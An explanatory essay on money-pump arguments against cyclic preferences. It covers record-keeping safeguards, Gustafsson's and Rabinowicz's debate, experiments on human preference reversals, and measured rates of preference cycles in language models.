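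An agent that only wants to keep its money can use its own preferences to decide which goods count as the same. If it would have paid $3 to swap its original A directly for an A₂, the lap was a roundabout way of buying something it wanted. If it doesn't care about the dot, it has paid $3 for nothing. This suggests giving goods a single row in the table whenever the agent is indifferent between them at the same level of wealth. An agent that doesn't care about the dot then puts A and A₂ in the same row, and it refuses A₂ and $7 because it once had A and $10.

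### Groups that drift

Small differences can add up within a group. Suppose A is a rug that comes in 101 shades, numbered from 0 for grey to 100 for deep blue. The agent can't see any difference between shades fewer than ten apart. It can see larger differences, and would gladly pay $1 to replace a grey rug with a deep blue one.

The agent starts a group with shade 0. It adds shade 9, which looks the same as shade 0, and then shade 18, which looks the same as shade 9. After twelve such steps the group includes deep blue, and an agent that once had a grey rug and $10 will refuse to pay $1 for the blue rug it wants.

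The agent could instead compare each rug on offer directly with every rug it has owned, and refuse to pay for one that looks the same as any of them. The exploiter then has to keep the rugs he sells it at least ten shades apart, so the agent can own at most 11 noticeably different rugs. If B and C also come in 101 shades, the agent can own at most 33 noticeably different goods in all, and at $1 a swap it can lose at most $32.

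Gustafsson considers a similar problem with the coffee drinker's three cups. He replies that we can tell two cups apart indirectly if only one of them tastes noticeably different from the third. This answers an objection about identity, but it would be a poor rule for recording holdings. Shade 0 and shade 1 would count as different because shade 10 looks different from shade 0 but not from shade 1. Every shade would then be a separate good, and the exploiter would have 303 goods to work with.

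| Goods that share a row in the agent's table | Separate goods | Most it can lose at $1 a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Only those it can't tell apart even indirectly | 303 | $302 |
| Any two that look the same side by side | At most 33 | $32 |
| Any two linked by a chain of goods that look the same | 3 | $2 |

Chains give the lowest limit, but they stop the agent from buying the blue rug. Direct comparison seems a better compromise because it blocks only purchases that look like something the agent has already owned.

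The agent could avoid grouping by refusing anything it likes less than a past holding. It would compare A₂ plus $7 with A plus $10, and refuse A₂ unless the dot was worth more than $3 to it. This rule blocks near-copies, but it still makes the agent turn down a C it would prefer.

### An umbrella sold in June

Sometimes the agent should take back a holding even though it recognises it correctly. Suppose someone has an umbrella and $10 in June, when it hardly ever rains. She sells the umbrella for $8. In October it rains every day, and she buys the same umbrella back for $12.

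| Month | What she owns |
|---|---|
| June, before the sale | Umbrella and $10 |
| June, after the sale | $18 |
| October, after buying it back | Umbrella and $6 |

She has the same umbrella as in June and $4 less. The rule against dominated holdings would have stopped her from buying it back, leaving her without an umbrella in the October rain.

Whether she should have sold it in June depends on how she used the $8 over the summer. If she spent it on something she needed, the $4 was like interest on a loan. If she didn't use it and knew the rain was coming, she would have done better to keep the umbrella. But in October it's too late to change that, and an umbrella may well be worth $12 to her.

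She cares about having an umbrella while it rains, which is a fact about a period of time, and a list of what she owned at separate moments leaves it out. The research group AI Impacts gives the similar case of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and later pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have pumped her, but she may have wanted to spend some time in Paris.

### States and histories

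Perhaps an agent can want to go around a money pump for its own sake, as a traveller can want a trip. Writers on online forums have argued at length about whether this makes the money pump argument empty. One side holds that preferences are properly about whole histories of the world. On this view, an agent that pays to go from A to B to C and back to A may prefer that history to keeping A, and if so it has lost nothing by its own standards.

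The other side replies that nobody ever chooses between complete histories, and that if we allow any preference over them, we can never show that anyone is inconsistent. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) accepts that, whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that puts exactly that history first. But it argues that whether the agent is consistent depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can describe its behaviour as consistent.

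Defenders of histories also point out that we can count histories as the same if they differ only in ways the agent doesn't care about. One defender describes someone who likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and who pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and Monday. Each week she ends up back in the same shirt with less money, but she has worn what she wanted every day. Now suppose she has a ticket for a red shirt to wear next Monday, and for that day she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. She swaps the red ticket for a yellow one and the yellow for a green one, then pays $1 to get the red ticket back. On Monday she wears the same red shirt she would have worn without trading, and she has $1 less.

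I think the second case shows that the pump still works when we compare histories instead of holdings, so long as the agent doesn't care about the trading itself.

 The swaps all happen before Monday, so she gets no use out of the yellow or green ticket.

The agent can build this into its record by entering each good with the time of its use. In the ticket case, "red shirt for next Monday" then appears twice, the second time with less money, so the agent refuses the last swap. The weekly swaps go ahead because last Monday's shirt and next Monday's are separate entries. But a good used on a new day counts as a new good, so an exploiter who waits for the agent to use each good can charge the agent repeatedly.

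Whether those charges are losses depends on what the agent got from the use. A commenter in *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* claims that a pumped agent gains something from every trade, since otherwise it wouldn't trade. Another replies that the agent later trades back everything it gained, intangible benefits included, and ends with strictly less than it had. The reply is right about the tickets but not about the week in Paris, which the traveller doesn't give back when she flies home. The same thread describes a schoolboy who accepts sandwiches that his classmates share freely, then sells them back when they are hungry. The classmates enjoy both the sharing and the eating, though they would have saved money by keeping their lunch.

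The agent can test such cases by pricing the whole cycle as one purchase. If it would pay $3 to have a B for a day and a C for a day before returning to A, it can go ahead. If it would pay only 50 cents for those two days, the other $2.50 is a loss, even if it liked each swap.

### Learning something between trades

An agent can also have good reason to return to A at a loss after learning something. Suppose it owns a painting it thinks is 90% likely to be genuine. A restorer says the painting is a copy, so the agent lowers its probability to 30% and pays $1 to swap the painting for another. A laboratory then finds that the restorer was mistaken, and the agent raises its probability back to 90%. Swapping back for another dollar would leave it with a dominated holding, the same painting but $2 poorer, even though each swap made sense given what the agent knew at the time.

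Gustafsson keeps such cases out of his argument by holding the agent's preferences fixed. To tell them from a pump, an agent whose preferences can change must record what it believed at each swap, what probability it gave each belief, and where the evidence came from. If the probabilities never changed, new information can't explain why the agent returned to an earlier holding.

If they did move, the agent can check whether they moved suspiciously often. Davis (2013), in *Bounding changes in probability over time*, studied reasoners who update their probabilities correctly as evidence arrives. He proved that the chance of a probability swinging up and down by at least α, *n* times in a row, is at most

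((1 − α)/(1 + α))ⁿ

when *n* is even. The painting's probability swings by 0.6, so each swing contributes a factor of 1/4.

| Times the agent sells the painting and buys it back | Swings | Greatest chance of this happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.25% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.39% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.02% |

A single return to an earlier holding is unremarkable, but after three, the agent should suspect its own reasoning or the people supplying the evidence, who may be working for the seller.

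The size of the swings matters as well as their number. Leike and Hutter (2014), in *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*, constructed models of fair gambles that oscillate indefinitely with high probability. Davis's bound means that probabilities can oscillate indefinitely only if the swings shrink.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a test that counts swings of every size. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. For a correct reasoner, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The owner of the painting starts with an uncertainty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its expected movement can't exceed 0.09, and the chance that its total movement will reach 1.8 is at most 5%. Five swings of 0.6 would produce that much movement.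 Davis's bound would detect a problem sooner here, but this test also works for an irregular mixture of large and small changes.

Failing the test doesn't prove that someone is running a pump. When Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events, they found about 20% more movement than correct updating would produce.

The agent would have to record both what it thought each good was worth and how widely the good's possible values were spread. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected value alone isn't enough. If a good might turn out to be worth anything from −$1,000 to $1,000, its expected value can swing between 1 cent and 99 cents many times without any error in reasoning.

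### Losses that leave no trace in holdings

The opening post of *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* suggests that pumps might be hard to spot because exploiters collect labour, time, affection, attention or status instead of money. An agent that records only goods and money would miss these losses.

Time is the easiest of these to add. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a forum post, describes an agent whose preferences run in a circle but are too weak for anyone to charge it for a swap. It would trade around the circle for free any number of times. If the circle has three swaps of ten minutes each, the agent loses half an hour each time around, while its goods and money stay the same. It could keep a running total of the hours it spends trading and treat them like fees. It could also count services, such as mowing a seller's lawn, as payments. One total for all partners is enough,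 because it doesn't matter which partner received the service.

The agent needs a total of this kind for risk too. Suppose each seller asks for a guarantee instead of a dollar: the agent must pay $100 if a certain borrower defaults, which has a 1% chance. After one lap the agent has A and $10, as before, but it has given three guarantees with an expected cost of $3. After ten laps it has given thirty, and if the defaults are independent, it has a 26% chance of having to pay at least once. Each seller's account shows only a few small risks. The agent must therefore count its promises as part of its holding, whoever received them.

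Promises that other people make to the agent are different, because their value depends on who made them. If Smith has delivered late four times and Jones has always been punctual, a B that Smith promises for Friday is worth less than one that Jones promises. The agent should keep this information in a per-partner record, along with the quality of services it has received. A bad haircut or a careless repair harms the agent in a single dealing, so the agent can see it without adding up its other accounts. The record can't protect the agent from a cheat who returns under a new name, but the agent can ask strangers to deliver before it pays and give credit only to partners who have earned it.

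The agent needs both a combined record and a per-partner record of the information it discloses. Suppose it tells Smith its date of birth, Jones its address and Brown the name of its bank. It still knows everything it knew before, so its holding hasn't changed, and each account shows one fairly harmless disclosure. But if the three names belong to one person, he may now know enough to impersonate the agent. So before it answers another question, the agent should add up what it has told everyone, as though they were all the same person. It needs the per-partner record in case a secret it told only Smith gets out, so that it knows whom to stop trusting.

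## Whether it is rational to act on past holdings

An agent that keeps a good record can tell when it is about to pay for something it once had for free, but it may still prefer that thing to what it owns now. Suppose it remembers starting with A and $10, now has C and $8, and can trade C and $1 for A. It prefers A and $7 to C and $8. Philosophers disagree about whether remembering its earlier holdings gives it any reason to refuse the trade.

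### The sunk-cost objection

Gustafsson argues that an agent's past holdings don't affect which answer is rational. He draws the agent's choices as a tree, with a branch for each answer it could give to each offer. Under separability, only the branches the agent can still reach affect which answer is rational. An agent with C and $8 can accept the offer and end up with A and $7, or refuse and keep what it has. It can't get back to A and $10 either way.

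The argument starts from the idea that a full description of an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. It would therefore be irrational for the agent to choose the fully described outcome it likes less at the moment of choosing. The agent prefers "A and $7" to "C and $8", so if these are full descriptions, it should pay the dollar to trade C for A.

The agent could reply that these descriptions are incomplete, because it also cares about not being pumped. Gustafsson answers that the free A is a sunk cost. The agent has lost it whether it accepts or refuses, so he thinks it would be irrational to care about that loss for its own sake. On his view, it is irrational to pay for something while you could keep it for free, but not necessarily once that option is gone.

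Suppose a second agent with the same preferences inherited a C and $8 this morning and has never traded. Few people would object if this heir paid a dollar for an A. Both agents have the same goods, money and options, so separability requires them to make the same choice. The agent that refuses dominated holdings violates this requirement by turning down a trade that the heir accepts.

Gustafsson discusses an example from Machina in which the past seems to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. The coin lands in Abigail's favour, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, although the toss is over. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. The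 mother therefore isn't giving weight to an option that is no longer available.

A pumped agent could try the same defence and say that ending up with A and $7 is worse if someone cheated it along the way. That may be a fair description when one exploiter arranged all the trades. But the agent can end up with the same holding after trading with three honest dealers, and in that case nobody has cheated it.

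The most disputable premise is the one that limits what an agent may care about. Gustafsson concedes that it goes beyond purely formal decision theory, which sets no such limits. Without a limit, an agent that hates to complete a cycle of trades can refuse the last trade and still do what it most prefers. But we could then also explain away any inconsistency, just as a dot of paint could turn a preference cycle into a ranking.

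The objection is much weaker against an agent that can't compare its options. The owner of the Fabergé egg doesn't go against any preference when she refuses to pay a dollar to get it back. Gustafsson objects only that rationality can't require a policy like hers. In a forum comment on such a policy, Gustafsson wrote that the option you could have chosen earlier "should not concern you" at the later choice. She may still refuse, and refusing protects her money whether or not rationality requires it.

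### Pricing the trades together

Schick points out that an agent need not value its trades independently. This clearly helps the agent if the three sellers arrive together, because it can then decline the whole set of trades.

When the offers come one at a time, the agent can no longer decline the first two by the time it hears the third. The earlier trades might still affect its answer because they left it with less money, so it now values each dollar more. That is compatible with separability, but the heir also has only $8 and would refuse for the same reason. We can explain why the agent refuses and the heir accepts if the trades matter in themselves, so that the A is worth less to the agent because it once had one for free. But Gustafsson calls this kind of preference irrational. Schick's reply is therefore compatible with separability before the trading starts, but it gives the agent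 no reason to stop at C and $8 that the heir lacks.

### Using the record to predict offers

The agent could also treat its record as evidence about future offers. Two strangers have each sold it the next good in its cycle, and a third is offering another. It might conclude that if it takes the A, someone will soon offer it a B. Separability lets it take later offers into account because it can still reach them. The heir has no such evidence, so the two agents can rationally give different answers.

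Whether the agent should accept an offer depends on how many more it expects. If a refusal ends the series, the agent may expect just one more offer after this one, to swap its A for a B and pay a dollar. It would accept that offer, so taking the A now means ending with B and $6. It prefers to keep C and $8, so it refuses the A.

If the agent expects two more offers, its decision reverses and it pays for the A. Once it had A and $7, it would refuse the B, because accepting would lead to C and $5. Taking the A now therefore means keeping A and $7, which it prefers to C and $8. The decision keeps alternating with each additional offer the agent expects, so a forecast that is wrong by one offer gives the wrong decision. If the agent expects no more offers, it has nothing to predict, so it takes the A and completes the lap.

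Predicting a persistent exploiter doesn't help the agent either. An agent that reasons backwards accepts all three of the exploiter's offers, and Rabinowicz proves that the same holds for any fixed number of offers and any length of cycle, provided the fees never outweigh the agent's preferences. At each offer before the last, the agent foresees that it will accept all *m* offers still to come, so it chooses between *m* + 1 more trades and *m*. The extra trade leaves it with the next good in the cycle, which it prefers even after paying one more fee. An agent convinced that it faces such an exploiter would therefore have a reason to keep paying.

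Strangers also provide weaker evidence than a single seller would. Suppose the agent gives a 1% chance that there is an exploiter and otherwise expects strangers to offer the next good half the time. Before any trading, it puts the chance that the next stranger will do so at 50.5%. Three such offers raise that to only 53.7%. Splitting the cycle can't change the agent's total loss, but it can make the next offer harder to predict.

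The agent would learn faster if it had no fixed opinion about how often honest strangers make suitable offers. If it began by thinking every frequency equally likely, three suitable offers in a row would lead it to expect a fourth with 80% probability. It could conclude this without suspecting that the sellers were connected, and in a market full of honest dealers it would be right, but it would still have to know when the offers would stop.

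### Paying a dollar at the start

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the Upfront Money Pump to show that even an agent that knows every offer in advance can lose money. In a version relabeled to fit the usual cycle, the agent begins with A and $10. The exploiter first offers to let it keep A for $1. If it refuses, he offers a free swap of A for C, and if it refuses that too, a free swap of A for B. Accepting any offer ends the series.

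The agent works backwards from the third offer:

| Offer | If it accepts, it ends with | If it refuses, it ends with | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: a B for its A | B and $10 | A and $10 | Accept |
| Second: a C for its A | C and $10 | B and $10 | Accept |
| First: pay $1 to keep A | A and $9 | C and $10 | Accept |

The agent pays a dollar at once for an A that it could have kept for nothing by refusing three times. Gustafsson blames the preferences that make this payment sensible. He doesn't blame the agent for paying, since it can foresee that it would not refuse three times.

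The agent's reasoning doesn't depend on who makes the offers. The table would be the same whether the exploiter used one name or three, because it lists only what the agent would own after each answer. But the agent has to know that paying the first seller will keep the other two away. Unconnected strangers would have no reason to stay away, so an exploiter who used several names would have to let the agent know that the offers were linked, and would lose the concealment that the extra names gave him.

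An agent that considered only the current offer would do well in the Upfront Money Pump. It would see no point in paying for its own A, refuse C because it prefers A, and accept B. It would end with B and $10, which it prefers to what it started with. The pump works only on agents that can foresee the later offers, unlike the split cycle, which works on agents that can't.

The design also avoids a weakness in the version with repeated offers, where the agent has to predict what it would do after refusing an offer that, according to backward reasoning, it would be irrational to refuse. After such a mistake, the agent might well stop trusting itself to choose sensibly later, and the prediction would then fail. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need to assume only that the agent stays rational and keeps trusting itself as long as it has made no irrational choice.

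Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose it is rational to refuse to pay. The agent then reaches the second offer still trusting itself. Suppose it is also rational to refuse the C. The agent would then take the B at the third offer, but it prefers a C to a B, so refusing the C was not rational. Refusing to pay therefore leads to C and $10. The agent prefers A and $9, so refusing to pay was not rational either.

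The exploiter can take much more than a dollar by making the series longer. The last offer could be to trade the A and $1 for a B, the one before it to trade the A and $2 for a C, and the one before that to keep the A for $3. If each earlier offer costs a dollar more, the first of nine offers is to keep the A for $9. An agent that reasons backwards accepts this and is left with the A and $1, as it would be after three laps of the ordinary pump. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz raise the price by a cent at a time and extract over a million dollars in one payment.

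### What a safeguard costs

In the version with three offers, an agent that refuses dominated holdings doesn't pay the dollar, because A and $9 is its starting good with less money. It then takes the C, since it would otherwise end up with the B. It still has its $10, but it likes C and $10 less than A and $9, the holding it refused, so by its own preferences it would have done better to let the exploiter pump it.

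The agent does better if it refuses anything it likes less than a past holding. It then takes the B, turns down both the C and the payment, and ends with B and $10, which it prefers to A with either $9 or $10. But it has to refuse a C, which it prefers to a B, knowing that it will end up with a B.

Gustafsson discusses a related policy called self-regulation, which Arif Ahmed has defended. An agent following it avoids, where possible, any choice that might lead to an outcome it wouldn't choose if offered all the available outcomes at once. It therefore refuses to pay for its own A. One of Ahmed's replies to critics is that the agent escapes exploitation even if it is irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to whether the preferences are rational, but it matters a great deal to an agent that wants to keep its $10.

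### Choosing a safeguard in advance

The agent could try to avoid these conflicts by choosing its policy before trading begins. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* objects that Gustafsson's arguments all rely on separability, and claims that updatelessness invalidates that assumption. Roughly, an updateless agent follows the policy that looked best in advance, even if it would later prefer something else.

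An agent with cyclic preferences has trouble judging which policy is best. In the original pump, three sellers offer the agent a B, a C and an A in turn, for a dollar each.

| Policy | Final holding |
|---|---|
| Accept any swap it prefers | A and $7 |
| Refuse dominated holdings | C and $8 |
| Refuse anything it likes less than a past holding | B and $9 |
| Refuse every swap | A and $10 |

The agent prefers the first result to the second, the second to the third, the third to the fourth, and the fourth to the first. Its preferences among policies therefore form the same cycle as its preferences among holdings. Someone who sold safeguards could charge it for each switch to a policy it prefers.

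Gustafsson's weaker test for choosing among several options can at least rule out having no safeguard, because it rejects A and $7 while A and $10 is still available. It allows the other three results. An agent that applied the test in advance would have a reason to adopt some safeguard, but no decisive reason to adopt any particular one.

The agent would then have to keep to its choice, which it could do by asking its bank to block any payment that would leave it with a dominated holding. This is consistent with separability, because the agent can no longer reach the blocked trade. However, Gustafsson argues that binding yourself in this way is an extra option that belongs in the decision tree. If the agent has no such device, or the device costs too much, it still faces the original problem.

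Rabinowicz thinks that an agent can stick to a plan without any device. The agent still makes a decision at each step and could depart from the plan, so he sees no need to add an option to the tree. He regards this resoluteness, which the philosopher Edward McClennen championed, as a kind of self-control that people have in varying degrees and can improve with practice. It would let the agent stop at C and $8. But Rabinowicz doesn't think rationality requires resoluteness, because whether a decision is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values when it decides, not on how well it can control its later choices.

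### What the exploiter knew

A pump that relies on split identities breaks Gustafsson's rule that the exploiter must use no knowledge the agent lacks. Someone who trades under three names knows that all three are his, and that he will offer a C and an A after the B. The agent knows neither, so its loss may show only that it was ignorant.

The agent can be excused for the first two trades because it didn't know that anyone would offer it an A, and without that offer it would have bought two things it wanted. It doesn't have that excuse for the third trade, because by then it knew that it had started with A and $10 and that accepting would leave it with A and $7. The exploiter hid only his identity, so learning that the three sellers were one person would not have changed either figure, and the agent would make the same trade if they were three honest dealers.

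Yet if separability is correct, the agent's knowledge of its past gave it no reason to refuse. Gustafsson therefore can't condemn any of the three trades. The agent made the first two without knowing what offers would follow, and the third gave it something it preferred. To find fault with its preferences, he needs a case in which the agent knows all the offers beforehand. The Upfront Money Pump is such a case.

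An agent can know what offers it will get without knowing who is making them. Gustafsson mentions Briggs's suggestion that the test should be whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects. If an agent expected three strangers to offer it B, C and A, and then got those offers, it would have been right about everything that affected its trades. By this test, it couldn't excuse its loss by pointing out that one person controlled all three identities.

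### Whether being exploitable proves irrationality

Rabinowicz accepts that an exploiter can pump a well-informed agent with cyclic preferences, but he doubts that this makes the preferences irrational. We can ask both whether preferences serve an agent well and whether the agent has good grounds for them. The coffee drinker has a sensible reason for each of her preferences. If grounds count separately, losing money might not be enough to make those preferences irrational.

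He compares her situation with that of a woman who fears that someone will brainwash her into doubting a certain claim. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that tomorrow she will give the claim a probability of exactly 1/2. She also thinks that, if this happens, the claim will really be 3/4 likely to be true. Today a bookmaker sells her two bets:

- The first costs $1 and pays $5 if her probability tomorrow is 1/2.
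- The second costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, and he refunds the $15 if her probability tomorrow is not 1/2.

She considers both bets fair. If her probability turns out to be 1/2, the bookmaker buys back the second bet for $10, a price she then considers fair. She gains $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the second. If her probability turns out to be anything else, she gets her $15 back on the second bet and loses $1 on the first. She loses $1 either way, even though it was reasonable to distrust an opinion that brainwashing would give her.

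She could refuse today's bets if she saw the trap. But a persistent bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today, and he can add a small bonus to each bet so that she gains by taking it.

Rabinowicz recognises that the comparison is imperfect, because the woman expects her judgement to get worse, while the agent with a preference cycle expects to keep the same preferences. He therefore adds the case of a couple who share their property. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B. An exploiter can offer the wife B in exchange for the couple's A, then the husband C for B, then the wife A for C, charging $1 each time. The couple lose $3, although neither has cyclic preferences and each trade was reasonable for the person who made it. Rabinowicz thinks that one person's decisions at different times can be disconnected in much the same way.

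Gustafsson answers comparisons of this kind in reply to Hedden, who likens a person's earlier and later selves to two players who each do what is best for themselves and so leave both worse off. Those players get into trouble because they want different things. An agent with a stable preference cycle wants the same things throughout and knows at each step what it has already done, so it should have no trouble coordinating with itself. This difference also weakens the comparison with the couple. They would be safe if the husband adopted his wife's preferences, but the agent's earlier and later selves already agree and still lose money.

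Once the agent has C and $8, it could escape the pump by ceasing to prefer A and $7. It could then refuse the third trade without going against any preference or giving weight to a sunk cost. McClennen's resolute agent does something like this, since adopting a plan changes what it later prefers. Gustafsson thinks this concedes the argument, because he takes the agent's need to give up its cyclic preferences to keep its money as a sign that they were irrational to begin with.

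He would presumably think the same of an agent that adopts a single valuation of all its holdings. Rabinowicz could reply that this agent has admitted only that its cyclic preferences were expensive. An agent that keeps its cyclic preferences and refuses dominated holdings admits neither, but it has to turn down a trade it still wants when someone offers it an A for its C and a dollar.

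## What has been observed in people and in AI agents

Experimenters have run money pumps on people, and most participants soon stopped losing money, mainly by lowering a price they had named. In doing so, they gave up part of the cycle of preferences that the pump exploited. But the experimenter made all the offers, so nobody had to connect trades with different partners.

### Prices that disagree with choices

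These experiments use a pattern called preference reversal. People choose between a safe bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a long shot, with a low chance of a large prize. Many choose the safe bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the evidence. In one experiment with real payoffs, by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, about 32% of all choices followed this pattern and about 5% followed the opposite one.

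An exploiter can pump someone who answers this way. Lichtenstein talked a student through one cycle of the pump in an interview that Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* dates to May 1968. According to the transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, the long shot gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost him 150. The safe bet gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost him 100. The bets had almost the same average value, about 385 and 386 points. He had chosen the safe bet all three times, but he priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550.

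| Trade | The student gives | The student gets |
|---|---|---|
| First | 550 points | The long shot |
| Second | The long shot | The safe bet |
| Third | The safe bet | 401 points |

After the second trade he said, "I'm losing money." He then accepted the third, which was a good trade on its own because it paid him a point more than his price for the safe bet. He ended with no bet and 149 points fewer than he started with.

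The rule against dominated holdings would not have helped him. It would have blocked the third trade, leaving him with a bet worth 386 points on average, for which he had paid 550. His expected loss would have been 164 points instead of 149. The rule limits how often an agent can overpay, but this student had overpaid heavily in the first trade.

After seeing the loss, he still didn't know which answer to change. Lichtenstein pointed out that lowering his price for the long shot to 399 points would make him consistent, but he felt the long shot was worth more. He didn't want to switch his choice either, because he would still be happier playing the safe bet.

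A preference reversal isn't always a preference cycle. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by having people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. If someone priced the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3, for example, a sum of $4 would lie between the two prices. Braga reports that of 620 reversals where the sum lay between the prices, only 10% were cycles. In about 66%, the person chose the money over either bet, although they had priced the long shot above it.

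Most of these people therefore valued the long shot more when they named a price than when they made a choice. An exploiter who can hold them to both answers can still take their money, just as he could exploit an agent that used one valuation with Smith and another with Jones.

### Laps for real money

In an experiment that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien published in 1985, people chose between the two bets in each of six pairs and set a price for all twelve bets. The experimenter then ran the money pump on some of them, once for every pair in which they had chosen one bet but priced the other higher. If someone had chosen the safe bet but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5, the experimenter sold them the long shot for $5, swapped it for the safe bet and bought that back for $3. The person lost $2 of the $7 they had started with. Nobody had warned them about the pump, but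 they knew the experimenter could make any trade consistent with their answers.

Everyone then did the whole set of tasks again. Braga gives the averages for those who went through laps and for a comparison group who did not:

| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Price gap, first run | Price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laps after the first run | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
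| No laps | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Price gaps are better evidence of learning here than the number of reversals. A price gap is the difference between someone's prices for the two bets in a pair they reversed, which is also the amount they lose in a lap. The gaps shrank by 46% among people who went through laps and by 29% among those who didn't. Reversals fell by about a third among people who went through laps and by about a ninth among the others, but the people who went through laps had started with more reversals, and the two groups reversed almost equally often in the second run.

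Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made the lesson much clearer in an experiment published in 1990. Their 83 subjects saw three pairs of bets, one pair at a time. If someone reversed, the experimenter immediately took them through a lap, then asked about the same pair again, and repeated this until the person's answers were consistent. The 29 people who reversed on the first pair stopped reversing after an average of 1.7 laps.

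By the third pair, 40 people had gone through at least one lap. Only one of them reversed, compared with six of the 43 people who had never gone through a lap. The 40 had all shown earlier that they were prone to reversals, so the difference probably understates how much they learned.

Chu and Chu's subjects may have learned only a narrow lesson, though. Braga points out that they could not play the bets. They could stop losing by giving any two answers that matched, whether or not the answers reflected what they wanted.

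In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that people stopped reversing their preferences by lowering the values they stated. The effect carried over to hypothetical choices, including lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In a later experiment, Cherry and Shogren found that people learned the same lesson from made-up examples of money pumps, without losing real money.

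Lowering the price of the long shot brings a person closer to trading by a single valuation, so these people were not using either kind of record as a defence. They only needed to remember the trades long enough to see what was wrong with their prices.

### What people learn when nobody shows them the loss

A money pump would be harder to notice if it were split across several trading identities. Chu and Chu's subjects lost money to one person, in three steps, right after giving the answers that caused the loss. If three strangers had made the trades over three weeks, each subject would have had to work out alone that the trades were connected.

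Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, doubt that the experiments tell us much about ordinary markets. They say that people usually meet money pumping as open as that in the experiments only in confidence tricks. They think people avoid these tricks less through consistent preferences than through simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep or by email, which in effect means refusing strangers.

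People might still learn from ordinary trading, without anyone running a money pump on them. James Cox and David Grether tested this in 1996 with auctions in which five people each named a selling price for a bet. The person with the lowest price sold the bet at the second-lowest price, and the other four played it. Among people who chose the safe bet over the long shot, 75% priced the long shot higher in the first auction, but only 28% did in the fifth.

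Loomes and colleagues suspected that some of this change came from people copying the market. The selling price in these auctions is usually below what most people ask. If people move their prices towards it, their prices for the long shot fall furthest, because those prices vary most to begin with. When they ran repeated markets that controlled for this, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversal did not. Trading experience alone may therefore not remove the preferences that a money pump exploits.

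### Two choices on one sheet of paper

People can also fail to combine two decisions when they have both in front of them. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, asked people to read both of the following choices before answering either:

- gain £2.40 for certain, or take a 25% chance of gaining £10
- lose £7.50 for certain, or take a 75% chance of losing £10

Many people like a certain gain but will gamble to avoid a certain loss, so they take the certain £2.40 and the risky loss. Together, these choices give them a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The opposite choices would have given them a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is 10p better whatever happens.

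In a laboratory experiment with real money, 28% of 53 people picked the worse combination. Another 45 people saw the four possible combinations with the amounts already added up, and none of them picked it. Rabin and Weizsäcker also gave a representative sample of Americans a version with hypothetical stakes of up to $1,000. In this sample, 66% picked the worse combination when they saw two separate choices, and 6% did when they saw the totals.

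The pound or dollar amounts were the same in both presentations, so the difference in people's choices came from adding them up. The agent with three accounts faces a similar task. These people didn't have cyclic preferences, and no seller profited from them. But the result suggests that an agent shouldn't rely on noticing a bad total, even when it has all the figures. A table that automatically adds up the agent's trades would be safer.

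Splitting choices across separate screens had no consistent effect in two of the survey's examples. In one, 53% of people picked a combination that cost them $50 on average when two choices appeared on the same screen, and 44% did when the choices appeared on separate screens with four other tasks in between. In the other, the rate was 36% on one screen and 43% on separate screens. Perhaps most people judged the choices separately even when they appeared together. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people made about 89% of the decisions this way, on the strong assumption that everyone had the same attitude to risk.

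Showing people the combined amounts didn't always stop them from picking the worse combination. In the $50 example, 29% still picked it, and Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for this.

### How often language models choose in cycles

Researchers look for preference cycles in language models, the text-generating programs that run most AI agents, by having them make many choices between two options. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge which of two long answers to a question was better, and counted how often a model preferred one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. GPT-4o did this in 4.7% of the cases that could show a cycle, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in at least 25% of cases, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

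These are older models, and they had no money at stake when they judged answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) examined choices closer to trading, between investments with different average returns and risks. The models rarely produced cycles, even when they faced each set of options separately. Two numbers describe each investment, which may make investments easier to rank than essays. The paper treats separately the question of whether a model's choices stay the same when something economically irrelevant changes. If an agent's choices depended on wording, a seller could rephrase an offer until the agent accepted a swap it would otherwise refuse.

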